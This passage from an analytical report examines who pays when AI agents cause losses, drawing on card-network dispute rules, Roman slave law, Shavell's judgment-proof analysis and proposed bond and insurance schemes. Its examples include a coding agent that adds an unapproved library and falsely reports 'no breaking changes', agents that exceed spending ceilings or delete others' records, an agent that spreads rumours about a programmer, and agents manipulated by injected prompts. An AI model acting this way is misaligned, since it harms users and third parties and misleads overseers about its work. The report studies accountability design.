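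*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, lists four requirements in Visa's rules: defined payment instructions, identity verification, an acknowledgment of responsibility by the cardholder, and retention of order confirmations for 120 days. The instructions, identity check and retained confirmations produce evidence. The acknowledgment may only add evidence that the cardholder appointed the agent, or it may allow an issuing bank to reject a complaint because the cardholder accepted responsibility for the agent, which would leave the loss with the cardholder. Its effect depends on its wording and on how banks apply it, so the list alone does not establish a liability shift.

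TinyFish found neither a category for agent errors nor a field for the contents of a mandate in the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard. A merchant with a complete AP2 record would have to fit that record into a dispute process made for human purchases.

Agent purchases also fit badly into the networks' existing transaction classes. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy shoes when the price falls, and the agent finds a shop and pays three weeks later. FBT Gibbons explains that a cardholder-initiated transaction is meant to involve a person at the time of payment, so it triggers authentication that no agent can complete. A merchant-initiated transaction must refer to an earlier one that the cardholder started. If the agent chose the shop, there may be no earlier transaction. This matters for liability because authentication often determines who pays for fraud.

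Other tools identify the agent but do not determine who bears its losses. Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the user's identity, the authorisation and the completed purchase in one chain of credentials, for use in later disputes.

The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a complaint by Chargebacks911, a dispute-resolution company, that the industry has largely left liability for agent purchases unaddressed. Chargebacks911 sells services for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but TinyFish's list of gaps supports it. Banks are already testing agent payments with live cards and real merchants through a Visa programme that was expanded in April 2026.

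### When the merchant did nothing wrong

An agent can also cause a loss when the merchant is not at fault. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI for deciding whether agents have met their obligations, gives an example. A user needs a 100-watt laptop charger and allows an agent to spend up to $60 at approved shops. The agent pays $45 for the 65-watt version, and the shop sends what the agent ordered. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan expect the chargeback rules to give no grounds for reversing the payment, because the mandate is valid and the merchant has performed.

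Part of the gap comes from how the user wrote the mandate. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, so if the open mandate had required 100 watts and the merchant had checked that requirement, the sale would have stopped at the checkout. The harder cases are those in which nobody can express the user's wish as a constraint, or the agent wrote the constraint incorrectly. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan exclude the second case from their guarantee.

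RAILS applies the idea of a clearing house to agents. Before the work starts, the parties sign an obligation that sets out the task, the forbidden actions, the tests for success and the weakest evidence they will accept. The agent's own report is the weakest kind of evidence, signed receipts from disinterested systems are stronger, and mathematical proof is the strongest. After the work, several verifiers (programs, language models or people) judge the result and declare which evidence they used. RAILS discards any verdict that relied on evidence below the agreed minimum, then instructs a payment system to release, refund or forfeit the money.

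In the paper's main example, a company pays a coding agent $1,500 to fix a payments bug, and the agent's side posts $500 as collateral. The agent fixes the bug but adds an outside software library without the required approval, then reports "no breaking changes". A language model's verdict doesn't count because it relied on that report, but an automated check finds the library. RAILS releases $1,300, withholds $200 to cover the cost of removing the library, and holds the collateral during a 24-hour appeal period.

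The agent loses the $200 only if one proven breach outweighs the other verdicts, a rule the paper does not state. The default method for combining verdicts is a weighted majority, and four of the five remaining verifiers, including a human reviewer, passed the work.

The case also adds one cleared obligation and one policy violation to the agent's "passport", a record of its performance across jobs. RAILS uses passports to set the number of verifiers, the payment delay and the collateral required, so a bad record makes later jobs slower and more expensive. Merchants with too many chargebacks similarly face higher processing costs. Because an operator could escape a bad record by starting again with a new agent, the rules would have to treat agents with no history as risky.

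### The freight case

RAILS covers delegation between agents, which the current version of AP2 leaves out of scope. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's freight case, a client authorises an orchestrating agent to book freight capacity up to a fee ceiling. The orchestrator passes the search to a broker's agent, which passes the booking to a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent reserves a slot at a port for a fee above the ceiling. The payment goes through, and the reservation is effectively irreversible. A chargeback would not help, because the port provides exactly what it promised.

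RAILS treats each delegation as a new obligation, which both the delegating and receiving agents sign. Each obligation has its own hash, and the chain of hashes records how the task passed from one agent to the next. RAILS then judges each obligation separately.

The paper does not decide the case, but a hypothetical example shows how the record would help. Suppose the ceiling is $10,000 and the carrier's agent agrees to pay $14,000. The result depends on which obligations included the ceiling.

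| Obligations that include the ceiling | Orchestrator | Broker's agent | Carrier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The orchestrator's and the broker's | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| The orchestrator's only | Breach | No breach | No breach |

If the firms settle the loss one contract at a time, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, the loss falls on the first firm in the chain from the client whose own subcontractor kept to its contract. That firm is the carrier in the first row, the broker in the second and the orchestrator's operator in the third. Without the signed obligations, each firm could say that it had passed the ceiling on.

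The size of the client's loss is less certain than the breach. The client paid $4,000 more than it allowed, but it got a slot. If no port had a slot for less than $13,000 and the client would have paid that, its loss is $1,000. If it would have cancelled the shipment instead, the loss could be much larger.

RAILS also grades the decision to delegate. An agent's passport reflects whom the agent hired, on what terms and with what minimum standard of evidence. The right to delegate counts towards the risk score of the original job, and the rules can require stronger evidence for delegated work.

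In the first row of the table, the broker's agent passed on the ceiling correctly but still delivered a booking that exceeded it. The broker's agent chose badly if the carrier's agent had exceeded its limits on ten earlier jobs, but was unlucky if the carrier's agent had a clean record. The paper gives no formula for separating the two situations. Marking down the broker's agent in both would encourage careful vetting but also discourage every agent from hiring newcomers. Under agency law's rule on negligent selection, a passport would be good evidence of what the hiring firm could have known.

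De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that when a payment is instant and irreversible, RAILS can only detect the failure, assign fault and estimate the loss. A spending limit attached to the credential and passed down with it would have been more useful to the client, because it would have prevented the carrier's agent from making the payment. RAILS also doesn't hold any money. It can order an operator to forfeit collateral, but another institution must already have collected it.

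The paper's tests provide little evidence about chains like this one, because they measured whether payment should go ahead, not whether RAILS blames the right agent when several have passed a task along. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan compared RAILS with nine language models acting as judges on 180 synthetic cases. When defective work was supported only by the agent's own favourable report, the models approved between none and 96.7 per cent of it. RAILS approved none, but only because it rejected every claim with no better evidence, including the honest ones. In a separate simulation, a fixed high standard of evidence cleared no jobs, while a standard that varied with the stakes cleared 40.7 per cent.

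### Losses outside the network

All these systems deal with transactions between their participants. The owner of the deleted records in the three-firm case bought nothing from A, B or C, so it signed no mandate and has no payment to reverse or issuing bank to complain to.

A chargeback would also recover too little, because it can return only what the customer paid. If A had paid B $500 by card for the clean-up, a successful chargeback would return $500 to A, against a loss of $100,000.

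RAILS could come closer, because the obligation between B's agent and C's agent could forbid deleting other people's files, and the verifiers could include the owner's $100,000 in their estimate of the loss. But only the parties sign the obligation, and only they can appeal. If the clean-up left A's own records intact, A, B and C might all report a success, and RAILS could release C's fee before the owner noticed that its files were missing.

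## Ancient and medieval rules on owners, slaves and animals

An AI agent owns nothing that a victim could seize, and Roman lawyers faced the same problem with slaves. The law treated a slave as a thing, so he could not hold property, sue or be sued, yet slaves worked as shopkeepers, merchants, bankers and estate managers. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) dates the problem to the period after the second century BC, when military success greatly increased the number of slaves and masters entrusted them with more business. Under the Roman form of privity, a master could profit from his slave's deals without having to honour them, so suppliers became reluctant to trade with other people's slaves.

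The praetors, the magistrates responsible for litigation, gradually gave creditors claims against the master. The best known was a claim on the peculium, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned. Lawyers have since suggested backing software with a similar fund.

### What a Roman creditor could claim

Heine and Quintavalla describe six claims that arose from a slave's contracts. An older rule, noxal liability, covered wrongs such as theft or damage.

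| Claim | When it applied | What the master owed |
|---|---|---|
| *Actio exercitoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a ship | The whole debt |
| *Actio institoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a shop or other business | The whole debt |
| *Actio quod iussu* | The master ordered the deal or ratified it later | The whole debt |
| *Actio de peculio* | The slave had a fund and made a deal | The debt, up to the value of the fund |
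| *Actio de in rem verso* | The deal enriched the master | The amount of the enrichment |
| *Actio tributoria* | The master knew that the slave was trading with the fund's stock | A fair share of that stock |
| Noxal liability | The slave committed a wrong | Damages, or the slave himself |

A master who had expressly authorised the business owed the whole debt, but only for deals within the slave's appointment. A master who put a slave in charge of a wine shop, for example, owed for wine the slave bought but not for a racehorse. This is close to the modern rule on actual authority, and it leads to the same arguments about what an appointment covers.

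The claim on the fund avoided those arguments because a creditor could bring it even if the master had forbidden the deal, as Andrew Katz, a British technology lawyer, explains in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). The master was protected because he owed no more than the fund was worth. This approach has an advantage for an AI agent with an instruction as broad as "make $1 million", because nobody would have to decide which deals the instruction covered.

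The details come mainly from *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a translation of the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The fund could contain land, goods, unpaid debts and even other slaves, who might have funds of their own. A master could not enlarge the fund merely by writing in his accounts that he owed the slave something, because it grew "not by words but by business matters".

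The master could withdraw the fund whenever he liked, but he remained liable if he reduced it by fraud. He could also deduct whatever the slave owed him before any other creditor was paid. Suppose a fund holds trading stock worth 30 gold coins, and the slave owes 20 coins to his master and 40 to a supplier. Under the ordinary claim on the fund, the master deducts his 20 coins and the supplier gets 10. Under the *actio tributoria*, the master and the supplier share the stock in proportion to their debts, so the supplier gets 20. A market of agents should copy the second rule or pay the operator last. Otherwise an operator could bill its own agent for computing time and collect before the agent's victims are paid.

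Noxal liability capped the master's loss at the value of the slave, since he could hand the slave over instead of paying. According to Katz's SCL article, the master and the victim usually agreed on a sum of money. Katz calls the system a blunt instrument because the slave's value was unrelated to the harm.

### The digital peculium

Katz proposed a register of software agents in 2008. An operator could leave its agent off the register, but would then probably be strictly liable for everything the agent did. If the operator registered the agent and backed it with a ring-fenced fund, the operator's liability would be limited to the fund. This limit would not apply if there was fraud or if dangerous goods killed or injured someone.

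A Roman creditor could hardly find out how much the fund contained or how many other people already had claims on it. The register would show both by recording each agent's owner, the size of its fund and its contingent liabilities, meaning sums it might yet have to pay. Before each deal, the two sides would agree on a maximum exposure, and the register would set that amount aside until the deadline for claims passed or both sides confirmed that they were satisfied. If an agent has a $30,000 fund and two open deals with an exposure of $10,000 each, a third customer can see that only $10,000 is free.

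A bank or insurer would back the fund. It would ask for the full amount at first, then replace part of it with insurance, for an annual fee, as it learned how risky the agent was. Katz credits the idea of a deposit to Giovanni Sartor and the idea of insurance to Curtis Karnow.

Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, developed the comparison between robots and Roman slaves in *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011), treating robots as autonomous agents that are legally things. He considered a "digital peculium" in a later book. Izumo takes up this suggestion in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* because he thinks it is premature to give robots legal personhood.

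Heine and Quintavalla think this literature has concentrated too much on the fund, and that Rome's real achievement was to offer several claims side by side. An AI system's owner could have unlimited liability for the tasks it assigned to the system, while the producer or programmer might be liable for other acts. If several companies' pricing systems colluded without anyone's instruction, each owner could owe compensation because it had profited, even if nobody could say which system started the collusion. The fund would suit entrepreneurial agents that make deals nobody foresaw.

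Historians disagree about whether the limited or the unlimited claims came first. Heine and Quintavalla draw from this dispute the point that a lawmaker who wants owners to experiment will start with a cap on liability, while one who worries about the people dealing with them will start without one. Whoever sets the rules for a new market of agents has to make the same choice, and will be tempted to start with a low cap because the market needs operators to join.

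Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the peculium more abstractly, as an early case of the law giving effect to the acts of someone without legal personhood. They would treat an AI system's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of whether the people who built and used it were at fault. That evidence could help a victim prove a claim, but the proposal would not provide any money for compensation.

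### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

A fund works only if somebody has set one up. But three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed a scheme that also covers AI systems without a responsible owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* traces the scheme to medieval English animal law, which left most domesticated dogs alone and regulated dangerous ones through their owners. Among wild animals, people tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Weinstock's team has been studying the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217.

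The scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. Most of the examples below come from Weinstock's interview in the *Harvard Gazette*, "Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf" (2026).

| | Responsible owner | No responsible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
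| High danger | Pit bull: a military system, or one that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet |

The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for any harm it causes, and pit bulls also need closer regulation. The recommended rules for wolves would keep them away from anything dangerous. Agents would carry a digital collar, a standard set of data that names the owner and lists the agent's permissions and capabilities. A bank's website could turn away any agent without a collar, and a shop could let an agent browse but not buy.

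Weinstock expects true wolves to appear when thousands of agents report to one another and none has a link to a principal. He also worries about strays, agents that someone started for a task and then forgot. Industry-funded insurance pools or government funds could compensate their victims. He suggests that such agents might one day be able to sue and be sued, much as corporations can.

The scheme has a weakness in its idea of domestication, which combines having a responsible owner with being controllable. Harvard Magazine gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, which a victim can find and sue. For liability, losing control of an agent is very different from having no owner, because the owner can still pay. The fox example is also doubtful, because somebody presumably started the agent that spread the rumours, and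 the difficulty may only have been finding out who.

Collars would help with that, but not with the three-firm case, where the owner of the deleted records can easily identify firm C but can collect only $10,000 from it. A collar would be more useful if it also stated the size of the fund behind the agent, as Katz's register would.

### Funds in the three-firm case

Under Roman law, the owner of the records, having no contract with C's agent, would have no ordinary claim on its fund. The nearest remedy would be a noxal action, which would require C to pay for the damage or hand over its agent. But a master who handed over a slave lost a worker, whereas C could hand over a copy of its software and keep using the original. The market would have to demand something C cannot copy, such as the agent's registration and the good track record attached to it.

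It would be simpler to extend the fund to wrongs. Suppose B and C are now rich companies that have set aside $30,000 and $10,000 respectively to cover claims against their agents, and nobody can claim more than those sums from them. A has set up no fund, so all of its $1 million is still available to pay claims. The results are the same as when B and C were poor, so under several liability the victim is still $40,000 short.

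That shortfall is harder to defend now, because C could afford to pay its share but the rule excuses it. If A also capped its liability, by setting aside $50,000 for its agent, the three funds would total only $90,000. Even joint and several liability would then leave the victim $10,000 short.

The case for a cap is much stronger for debts between trading partners than for damage to outsiders. A Roman supplier chose to deal with the slave, and a firm that trades with C's agent today could look up the fund and ask for a larger one, or charge more for the risk. The owner of the deleted records had no such chance. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that liability insurance could cover harm outside contracts. A market's own cap would not bind the records' owner in court unless the law recognised it.

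### How a capped fund weakens the reason to take care

A small fund pays victims too little. It also makes accidents more likely, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, as firm B did at its firebreak.

If an operator's agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $5,000. A precaution that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss to $1,000. Someone who had to bear the whole loss would buy the precaution, because it saves $4,000 in expected losses.

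If an operator's liability is capped at a fund of size F, and F is below $100,000, the operator expects to pay 5 per cent of F without the precaution and 1 per cent of F with it. The precaution therefore saves it 0.04 × F, which exceeds $2,000 only if F is greater than $50,000.

| Fund | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the operator buy it for $2,000? |
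|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $100 | $400 | No |
| $30,000 | $1,500 | $300 | $1,200 | No |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $2,000 | Indifferent |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | Yes |

With funds of $30,000 and $10,000, neither B nor C would buy the precaution, even if each faced the entire claim alone.

The same argument holds in Shavell's model for any amount of care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, and L the loss. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral operator that is strictly liable up to F minimises x + p(x)F. It stops spending on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments, and if F is below L, it stops too early. If F is small enough, it takes no care.

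The calculation assumes that the $2,000 comes from outside the fund, which fits a ring-fenced fund. A firm that pays for the precaution from the assets that victims can seize has slightly less left to lose, so its threshold is slightly lower, at $49,500.

A negligence rule lowers the threshold further. If the operator owes nothing once it has taken the precaution, buying it removes the whole expected payment of 0.05 × F, so the purchase is worthwhile for any fund above $40,000. Shavell shows that, in general, people with few assets have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, where care only makes payment less likely. The advantage depends on a clear standard, such as a required test run before every deletion, and a way to check that the operator met it.

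Capped operators also take on too much risky work. Suppose a job would earn C $1,000 before accident costs, with the same 5 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss. The job is not worth doing, because the expected harm is $5,000 without the precaution, and the precaution and the remaining risk would together cost $3,000. But C, with a $10,000 fund, expects to pay only $500 and accepts the work. A negligence rule does not solve this, because an operator that has taken due care pays nothing for the harm that remains.

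Few operators in this position would choose to insure. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. A market could instead require a minimum fund, which in this case would have to be more than $50,000 under strict liability. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out people with few assets who ought to take part. Shavell's earlier paper also discusses making a richer party liable, which works if that party can control the one who causes the harm. In the three-firm case, A would be liable, provided it can dictate how B and C do the work.

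### Objections to the Roman model

Slaves, too, had reason to protect a peculium. They commonly used it to buy their freedom, so a bad deal could delay that by years. A master could also punish a slave as he pleased. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that the praetors could take these effects on slaves into account, and they think legal incentives of this kind would be useless for AI systems themselves. Katz similarly wrote that software could not be punished, rewarded or set free.

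If they are right, a digital fund has to work entirely through the operator. The fund's size then matters more than it did in Rome, where a slave might guard even a small fund carefully because he could use it to buy his freedom.

Another difficulty is that a Roman master was liable for a slave's wrong only if the slave was at fault, and fault is much harder to establish for software. Heine and Quintavalla suggest using "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" instead. Both standards are imprecise, and an agent can behave unpredictably without doing anything wrong.

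Some specialists in Roman law object to the comparison. Cursi (2026), in *IA*, an essay on civil liability for artificial intelligence, argues that a slave was a person under a master's power and so is not a meaningful parallel for an artificial entity. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, finds that the Romans treated slaves sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals. Claims against the master relied on both views, since they assumed that a slave could negotiate a deal but could not be sued for breaking it. Cursi's objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the legal status of AI from Roman law. It weakens the calculations about the fund much less, because they depend only on what the operator stands to lose.

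The moral objection to this model is that these rules helped people profit from owning other people. In the early empire a master had, at least in theory, the power of life and death over his slaves, and the peculium made slavery more profitable by letting him use a slave to trade at limited risk. Anyone who thinks a legal device cannot be separated from the purpose it served will reject the model for that reason alone. But the device did not depend on slavery. Roman fathers gave the same kind of fund to sons under their authority, who could not own property either, and modern companies also limit their shareholders' losses. A market of agents can adopt a capped fund based on those precedents instead of on slavery.

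## Bonds, escrow and insurance for agents

Firm C cannot set up a $50,000 fund alone, so either somebody has to back it or its customers have to hold back payment until they have checked the work. Builders deal with this problem through suretyship, online shops through escrow, and doctors through liability insurance. Since late 2025, several research groups have adapted these arrangements for AI agents.

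In suretyship, a third party, the surety, promises to pay if a contractor fails to perform. A city that hires a builder may ask for a performance bond. If the builder abandons the job, the surety pays the city up to the bond's limit and then claims the money back from the builder. Because the surety expects to be repaid, it checks the builder's finances first and may turn away a firm as poor as C. Most of the bonds proposed for agents are deposits rather than promises of this kind.

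In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment, releases it to the seller after delivery, and refunds the buyer if the seller doesn't deliver. This protects buyers from paying for nothing, but they cannot get back more than they paid.

In exchange for a premium, a liability insurer pays people whom its customer has harmed. It normally bears the loss itself, apart from a deductible that the customer pays. Insurance can therefore help outsiders, which escrow cannot. It also gives the customer less reason to be careful, so insurers use deductibles, exclusions and inspections to limit the risk.

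Without a bond, escrow or insurance, a customer whose agent fails depends largely on the vendor's contract for compensation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. For a customer that pays $500 a month, the cap is $6,000.

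### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines bonds, escrow and insurance in the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for when money moves during an agent's job. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Virtuals Protocol and the start-up T54 Labs.

ARS treats the agent's fee separately from any money the agent needs for the job. If an agent makes slides, the user can lose only the fee, so escrow is enough. If it trades currencies, the user has to hand over the money to be traded before anyone can check the result. For jobs like this, ARS adds collateral from the agent's provider and optional cover from an underwriter, who agrees to bear a stated loss for a premium.

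In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant offers a fee of 50 cents, the provider's agent asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement at that price. The $2 goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and requires $1 of collateral from the provider.
3. Once Andy has paid the premium and the provider has posted the collateral, ARS releases the $10.
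4. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator checks it against the agreement.
5. If the job passes, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If the agent loses the $10 in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets his $2 fee back, and the provider's $1 and up to $9 from the underwriter make good his loss.

If Andy declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. At these prices the underwriter risks $9 to earn 20 cents, so it loses money if more than one job in 45 fails.

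Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The median job put about $55 at risk, and the average chance of failure was 15 per cent. Users estimated each provider's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if it looked cheaper than the expected loss. Providers had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to post very little collateral and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to cover the full amount. When a provider refused, half the users went ahead uninsured and the rest cancelled.

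When the underwriter judged every risk correctly and charged only its expected loss, users took cover on 44.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent. When it charged double, users took cover on 12.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. An underwriter that recognised no risk charged nothing, covered 82 per cent of jobs and finished 67,483 in debt.

The 61 per cent figure overstates the benefit to users because it ignores the premiums they paid. If premiums are fairly priced, users as a group pay the underwriter about as much as they receive from it, so their real saving comes mostly from the providers' collateral. Failures also fell, but only because some jobs never ran. Because each provider's failure rate was fixed, the simulation cannot show whether collateral makes providers more careful. Hua, Peng and colleagues say they did not try to match real failure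 rates, and they consider risk estimates, rather than the settlement rules, to be the bottleneck.

### Which side effects a bond can cover

After a failed currency trade, everyone can see how much money is missing. Damage to a database is harder to value. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, therefore limit their system, Recourse, to damage that the parties can bound in advance and measure afterwards. They sort an agent's side effects into three classes:

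- Reversible effects have a reliable undo, such as going back to an earlier version of a file. Nobody needs to pay anything.
- Compensable effects stay within a defined set of resources, and agreed evidence can measure what is left after repair. Examples are an over-broad deletion that a snapshot can restore, a rewritten code repository that somebody has to repair by hand, and a wrong cloud setting that wastes a capped amount of money.
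- Excluded effects include leaked data, irreversible transfers and physical harm. Recourse does not cover them, and the designers want strict approval before an agent does anything of this kind.

Before the agent acts, its operator registers the permitted resources, the repair method, the evidence required, and a payout formula with a cap. The operator also deposits a bond in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money under fixed rules. A claim then proceeds as follows:

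1. Software connected to the agent signs a receipt for the action, including the state of the data before and after it.
2. The repair tool runs before anyone is paid. It produces another receipt, which lists what it restored and what is still missing.
3. The payout formula converts the receipts into a sum, for example from the number of lost rows and the minutes of downtime.
4. If the evidence is strong, the claimant posts a small bond and asserts the claim. Others have a set period in which to post their own bond and dispute it. If nobody does, the smart contract pays.
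5. Arbitrators decide claims with weak or incomplete evidence, within the agreed cap.

Strong evidence means a receipt signed by the infrastructure provider, such as the company hosting the database, or one that anyone can check against public records. If only the operator's own software signed the receipt, the dispute goes to arbitration.

In a synthetic database test, agents caused 6,796 units of harm. Local repair left 5,000 units uncompensated and Recourse left 2,470. Over ten sets of runs, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8 per cent compared with local repair. In the main test, Recourse avoided 1,332 units by running fewer of the risky actions, and its bonds paid for 1,198, less than half of the reduction. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. Bindschaedler and colleagues defend the blockchain mainly on the grounds that it stops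 an operator or platform from refusing to pay.

Recourse would do little for the owner of the deleted records in the three-firm case. If firm C's contract covered only A's files, Recourse would exclude the claim because the deletion would be out of scope. Even if the contract covered the owner's files, the payout might be small, since the paper's sample contract for deletions pays at most $1,000. Blockchain fees could add $278 to the cost of an undisputed claim, by the paper's illustrative estimate.

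### Who decides that harm occurred

Recourse pays an undisputed claim without a ruling, so it needs people to look for false claims. When both sides post equal bonds and inspection costs almost nothing, a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger has at least an even chance of winning. In a test where claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, uncompensated losses rose to about five times the normal level. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adjusting the bonds to attract challengers to valuable claims, but accept that small or unusual claims will stay exposed until someone pays people to monitor them.

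Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues give the decision to an independent verifier that runs a program. In their scheme, verifiable agent insurance (VAI), the agent's provider makes narrow promises, such as "email only the people on this list". It deposits a reserve and fixes a payout for each promise. Software signs a log of the agent's tool calls and regularly sends the user a hash of it, so the provider can't alter the log later without detection.

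A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a challenge, and the provider has three days to produce the log. If the log shows a breach, does not match the hash or is not produced in time, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the user's bond. Despite its name, VAI is closer to a bond than to insurance, because each provider pays out of its own reserve and providers do not pool their risks.

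VAI detected at least one violation in 63.6 per cent of the 709 violating runs across three benchmarks. Detection rose to 79.8 per cent after the researchers changed the software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. VAI raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent of clean runs with the original software and 7.4 per cent with the changed version.

Those averages depend heavily on AgentDojo, a benchmark of known attacks, so the researchers could write promises to fit the attacks, including one that forbade messages containing a specific phishing link. On the other two benchmarks together, VAI detected only 18 per cent of violating runs with the original software and 59 per cent with the changed version. VAI cannot enforce a subjective rule such as "never send money to people I don't like".

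Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and collect the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its promises even under attack. But a high payout then gives users more reason to attack the agent. A dishonest provider could use the same trick in its own sessions to empty the reserve before real victims claim. The designers reply that this would work only once and would ruin the provider's reputation, because anyone can see that the reserve is empty.

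Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, divide the verifier's work between machines and people. Hardware can attest which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed inside its sandbox, but deciding whether the result was harmful requires an audit or something like a court. They therefore treat each finding of harm as a claim that the parties can challenge and appeal. They think their scheme is unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested.

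### How large a bond must be

An operator has less reason to take care if the verifier might miss a violation, so the bond has to be larger. Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the probability of a violation by Δp. If the verifier detects a violation with probability d, the precaution saves an operator with a bond of B an expected Δp × d × B. The operator therefore has no reason to buy it unless

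B ≥ c / (Δp × d).

The precaution in the earlier calculations cost $2,000 and reduced the chance of a loss from 5 to 1 per cent. If detection is certain, the bond has to be at least $50,000, the same threshold as for a capped fund. If the verifier catches only half of all violations, the bond has to be at least $2,000 / (0.04 × 0.5), or $100,000.

| Chance of detection | Minimum bond |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 |
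| 79.8% (VAI with changed software) | $63,000 |
| 63.6% (VAI with original software) | $79,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 |
| 18.4% (VAI with original software, without AgentDojo) | $271,000 |

These sums are only enough to make this one precaution worthwhile. To make the operator bear the whole expected loss, the bond would have to equal the loss divided by the chance of detection. For a $100,000 loss and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the bond would be $200,000, and the market would have to decide who receives the $100,000 above the victim's loss.

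False alarms raise the minimum bond further, because an operator that takes the precaution may lose its bond too. If f is the false-alarm rate, d − f replaces d in the formula. With 63.6 per cent detection and 6.7 per cent false alarms, the minimum is about $88,000. If users challenged every job, a careful operator would forfeit about $6,400 per job on average while causing only $1,000 of expected harm, so many careful operators would leave the market.

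Bonds also tie up capital. If an operator's capital costs 8 per cent a year, holding a $100,000 deposit for one day costs about $22. Holding it for 90 days, to give victims time to discover the damage, costs almost $2,000, as much as the precaution.

Using the same deposit for several jobs is cheaper but risky if the jobs can fail together. The sample contracts in Recourse have bonds of ten times the maximum payout per claim. In tests, the shared bond absorbed bursts of eight failures but fell short in bursts of 16. Agents that run on the same model could easily fail in bursts like these. A shared bond can also weaken the operator's incentive to prevent failures, because once one large failure has used up the bond, further failures cost the operator nothing. Recourse limits the problem by admitting a new action only if the bond can cover all open claims plus the new action's maximum payout.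 Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues have not worked out how efficiently VAI uses capital. They suggest restaking, which uses one deposit to secure several commitments and so has the same weakness.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, would allow agents without assets to stake their reputation instead. A reputation stake ties up no money, but it also provides none to compensate anyone the agent harms.

### When an insurer posts the bond

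In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that an insurer post a stake for the agent. The agent pays a premium and may deposit a deductible, which the insurer keeps if misconduct is proven. As a condition of cover, the insurer can inspect the agent's private logs. Specialist insurers could check different risks, such as susceptibility to malicious prompts or the limits on a digital wallet, before a master insurer posts the final bond.

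A user who suffers a loss posts a small bond to file a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can escalate the claim to an outside verifier, and both sides post further bonds. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Hu and Chen analyse this as a game. The insurer has reason to vet and monitor agents because it loses its own stake when they misbehave. It also has reason to pay valid claims. By paying at once, it loses L, the user's loss, minus the deductible. By refusing, it loses L, its bond, the verifier's fee and some of its reputation. The agent gains G from misbehaving but loses its deductible S and future business worth V, so it behaves honestly if

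S + V > G.

Hu and Chen prove that, if this condition holds and the insurer's stake is at least L, there is an equilibrium in which agents are honest, insurers pay valid claims and reject false ones, and users take only valid disputes to the verifier. The proof also uses a condition on when users will escalate, which counts the user's loss twice. The corrected condition still holds unless the verifier's fee exceeds the loss and the bond combined.

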